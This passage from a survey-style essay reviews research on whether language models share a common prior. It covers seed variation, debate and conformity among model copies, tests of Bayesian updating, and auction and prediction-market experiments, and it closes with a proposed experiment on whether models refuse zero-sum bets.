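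*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses five of these runs at each size and compares the models' predictions at 4,662 places in a text. Comparing predictions is closer to comparing beliefs than comparing test scores is. But the text comes from the same collection as the training data, and we should expect the models' predictions to be most alike on such text, whatever the models believe about what caused it.

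Most seed studies use small models because repeated training is expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models that *PolyPythias* extends, estimates that training with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. The largest *PolyPythias* model trained with ten seeds has only 410 million parameters, so these results do not show how much the seed matters in much larger systems. Variation between seeds also affects ordinary comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that it raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

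### Copies of one model with different evidence

Konigsberg thought that copies of one model come about as close to a common prior as a non-Bayesian system can. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions easier to audit, is more cautious. It describes applying Aumann's theorem to debates between language models as a modelling assumption, because agents built from one base model only approximate the theorem's conditions.

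In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave copies of one model different evidence and compared the results with exact Bayesian answers. In one task, three copies each read a private sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection of a machine. Each copy reported a probability, and a formula combined the reports.

The formula must count the inspection only once. Suppose the inspection puts the odds of a fault at 4:1, and John's and David's sensors both point to a fault. Each sensor multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each man reports about 9.3:1. Multiplying the two reports gives about 87:1, which counts the inspection twice. Dividing by 4 gives the correct answer, about 21.8:1. With two sizes of the Qwen language model, the combined reports were exactly right for all 32 patterns of evidence.

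Reporting probabilities worked less well when one copy knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. As with the pizza offers that might or might not match, some of these facts are uninformative until someone combines them. Combining the reported probabilities gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases. When a program forwarded the specifications instead, the model that read them got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the probabilities their own evidence supported, so bad estimates did not cause the errors.

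A copy can also receive all the evidence and fail to use it. In another task, one copy sent a compressed table of 1,024 entries to a second copy, which had to look up one entry. The larger Qwen model got 22 of 25 cases right, and all 25 when it had eight times as much room to reason. So when two subagents have the same facts and still disagree, one of them may have made a mistake.

These results show that copies of a model can reason correctly about problems with well-defined probabilities. They give little evidence about whether the copies would agree on questions where they have to rely on assumptions they picked up in training.

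### Agreement through evidence or conformity

In a debate between language models, each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and then answers again. If they end up agreeing, they may have learned from each other or just followed the majority.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) models each agent's beliefs as a set of counts, much like John and David's imaginary orders. Whenever a peer gives an answer, the agent adds one to the count for that answer. Suppose John and David are copies, and each has 6 of his 10 counts on the right answer. David gives the right answer with probability 0.6, which moves John to 7/11, and a wrong one with probability 0.4, which moves John to 6/11. On average, John ends at

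0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

which is where he started. The debate changes his mind without bringing him closer to the truth on average. In this model, majority voting accounts for most of the benefit of having several agents, and the paper reports that experiments support the prediction about beliefs.

A listener who understood the situation could learn more from the same answers. If many copies independently chose the right answer 60% of the time, the most common answer would almost certainly be right. But taking the most common answer removes only random variation, not mistakes the copies share. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, the accuracy of a vote among samples from one model approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. If that share is 80%, adding copies will not raise the accuracy above 80%.

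Hu and colleagues offer a more favourable theory of debate. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), they treat debate as Bayesian inference and prove conditions under which it beats a majority vote. The two theories disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about what the agents can learn from each other. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if agents also report their confidence, and tend to be more confident when they are right, the average belief in the right answer rises as they talk.

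Conformity is a problem because agents can abandon correct answers to join a mistaken majority, as *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) describes. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared language models with human groups and found that the models followed their peers more closely than people did, though both gave some weight to their first answers. The comparison is rough because the paper's statistical model fitted the human discussions less well. Following peers can still help if it spreads information that only some agents had.

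The psychologist Solomon Asch found in 1951 that people gave in to a unanimous but mistaken group on about 32% of the critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts his experiment by showing a model seven peers who all give the same wrong answer. It also tests whether knowing who the peers are changes the model's response.

Giving in can be rational, because agreement among seven independent peers would be strong evidence. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the seven are worth only about two independent peers. If the seven are copies that have read the same prompt, the model learns little from them that it couldn't learn by answering the question several times itself. So a rational model should give less weight to copies of itself than to equally accurate strangers.

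To test whether a model treats its peers' answers as evidence or merely conforms to them, an experimenter could keep the answers the same and vary their sources. In one version, seven peers would each have read a different sensor, and in the other they would all have read the same one. A model that responded to evidence would shift further toward the peers' answers in the first version, while a model that merely conformed would shift equally far in both.

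### Parts of one network

Comparisons between whole models are only indirect evidence about subagents inside a network, because a part of a network, unlike a whole model, may have no output of its own to compare.

Dividing up the network's output does not solve this, because many divisions fit the same output. Suppose a network gives anchovy a probability of 0.88. In the model of Lee and colleagues, it could consist of two equally weighted subagents that both assign 0.88, or of one that assigns 0.98 and another that assigns 0.5, because multiplying and rescaling these also gives 0.88. The network behaves the same way whether its subagents are described as agreeing or disagreeing.

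An investigator therefore needs an independent reason to treat particular parts as subagents, for example that they receive different inputs or that disabling one changes the network's behaviour in a distinctive way. The investigator would then have to find a probability in each part and check that the network acts on it. To compare the parts' priors, they would also need each part's probabilities for every signal it could receive.

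### Whether models update coherently

Even models with a common prior may bet against each other if they respond badly to evidence. A basic check uses the fact that a Bayesian cannot predict the direction of his next change of mind, because if he expects to be more confident tomorrow, he should already be more confident today.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applied this check to language models. The researchers gave each model a series of random outcomes, such as coin tosses, let it generate more, and checked whether its predictions drifted on average as the series continued. Most models passed on short series of coin tosses but failed on longer ones. When the outcomes were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

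*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same principle to detect entrenchment. It measures how well a model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief as the model reasons, which should be zero for a Bayesian. If the model's probability usually rises when it starts above one half and falls when it starts below, the model is reinforcing what it already thought and not just responding to evidence.

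Coherence seems to improve as models become more capable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when they read new evidence. It tested them before the training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the result may not hold for assistants.

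Coherent updating does not imply a common prior. The two robots whose priors came from coin flips were coherent and still bet against each other. Non-Bayesian updating can also create a reason to bet where there was none. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), Alice and Bob each own 5 units of a good in all three possible states, so neither has any risk to insure. After they respond differently to public information, both prefer an exchange that gives Alice 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in the other two. With the utilities in the example, both would accept even if they disagreed only slightly, with Alice giving the second state a probability of 0.40 and Bob 0.38.

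### Trading with private information

In auctions, language models make a mistake much like the one behind many bets between people. Suppose several bidders privately estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them. The highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated it most. Suppose also that the estimates are spread evenly within 12 of the true value, and that one bidder, John, estimates 100. That is a fair estimate until he learns how it compares with the others. If it turns out to be the highest, he should lower it to 96 if he has one rival, or to 92 if he has four.

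*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that language models do not allow enough for what winning implies about the other bidders' information. The winners lost money on average in every version of the auction in which the winner pays its own bid.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) studied a similar kind of reasoning in a prediction market. Three agents shared a common prior that each of three yes-or-no signals was equally likely to be yes or no. Each agent privately saw some of the signals, and they took turns trading tickets whose value depended on all three. Eight of his original twelve teams were three copies of one model, and the other four were mixed. If every agent traded rationally, the price of the winning ticket would approach 1.

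| The "yes" ticket pays if | True signals | Signals each agent sees | Median final price of the winning ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least two signals are yes | all yes | its own | almost 1 |
| all three are yes | two yes, one no | its own | almost 1 |
| all three are yes | all yes | its own | 0.73 |
| exactly two are yes | all yes | the other two | 0.50 |

The last market is a version of the puzzle about three students in red hats. Each agent sees two yes signals and has to work out whether the third is also yes:

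1. The first agent thinks the hidden signal is equally likely to be yes or no, so it moves the price to 0.5. If it had seen two no signals, it would have moved the price to 0. Everyone can now infer that it saw at least one yes.
2. The second agent also moves the price to 0.5. If the third signal had been no, the second agent would have known from the first trade that its own hidden signal was yes. It would then have known the value of the ticket and moved the price to 0 or 1.
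3. The third agent can therefore infer that the third signal, the one it cannot see, is yes. All three signals are yes, so the "yes" ticket is worthless and the price should fall to 0.

The models could describe the hat puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it in the market. In April 2026 he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better in the three easier markets but not in the hardest one. In that market, they more often left the price near 0.5 instead of confidently moving it the wrong way.

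The agents in this experiment traded with an automated market maker that always offered a price and could lose money, so an agent whose probability differed from that price was right to trade. The experiment therefore does not test whether agents refuse purely speculative bets with each other, which theory rules out.

Other trading experiments leave the same question open:

- *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put 20 copies of one model in a market. According to Galanis, prices stayed close to the asset's fundamental value, while human traders produced bubbles. He reports that *Machine Spirits* (2026) found more varied behaviour, including speculative bubbles. Prices near the fundamental value are reassuring, but do not show that the agents would refuse a bet.
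- Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between frontier models. There the buyer and seller could both gain from a sale, so agreeing was often the right choice.
- *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gave ten GPT-5.2 agents private signals. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance for risk rarely traded, so the researchers removed them. Those agents preferred other investments, which need not mean that they understood why someone else was willing to bet.

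*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) offers a theory in which identical agents trade more than slightly different ones, where "trade" means failing to settle on stable strategies. In the model, an agent with limited computing power repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose John wins a penny when his choice matches David's, and David wins when it doesn't. If their sequences are the same length, John can copy David's, and David then wants to change his. If the lengths are 100 and 101, each of John's choices meets each of David's equally often over time, so neither can exploit the other in this way. With trade defined this way, the result does not imply that copies of one model would accept a speculative bet.

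### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models refuse a zero-sum bet based on private information. An experimenter could run one using only the models' posteriors.

1. Choose a question with a few possible answers that the models have to judge from what they learned in training. Prepare several reports that each model might receive.
2. Ask each model, in separate runs, for its probabilities after each report. Repeat the questions in different words to see how much its answers vary.
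3. Calculate the prior distance between the models and compare it with the distance between repeated runs of the same model.
4. If the models' priors clearly differ, offer the bet that both should expect to win. If a common prior fits, offer a bet that looks good to each on its own report but that both should refuse.
5. Repeat the test with copies of one model, models that differ only in their seed, and models from different developers.

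The third step matters because, when the states form a loop, small errors almost always rule out an exact common prior. Suppose John puts the probability that his type matches David's at 0.72 and David puts it at 0.70, whatever type each has. Their prior distance is 0.02. If John's answer varies by 0.03 when the experimenter rewords the question, that distance is no evidence that their priors differ.

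Some models might refuse every bet because their training discourages gambling, so the experiment also needs bets that they should accept. It should also vary the information each model has about the other. A model that accepts a bad bet from a copy of itself but refuses the same bet from a perfect reasoner may be allowing for the copy's mistakes.

A separate game could distinguish neglecting the other side's information from simply being eager to trade. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses one in which a company is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, but only the owner knows its value. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the company is worth to her.

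| Company's value to the owner | Best offer | Offer from a buyer who ignores what acceptance implies |
|---|---|---|
| evenly spread from 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| evenly spread from 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

A model that failed to account for the owner's information would offer too much in the first case and too little in the second, whereas a bias toward buying alone would make it offer too much in both.
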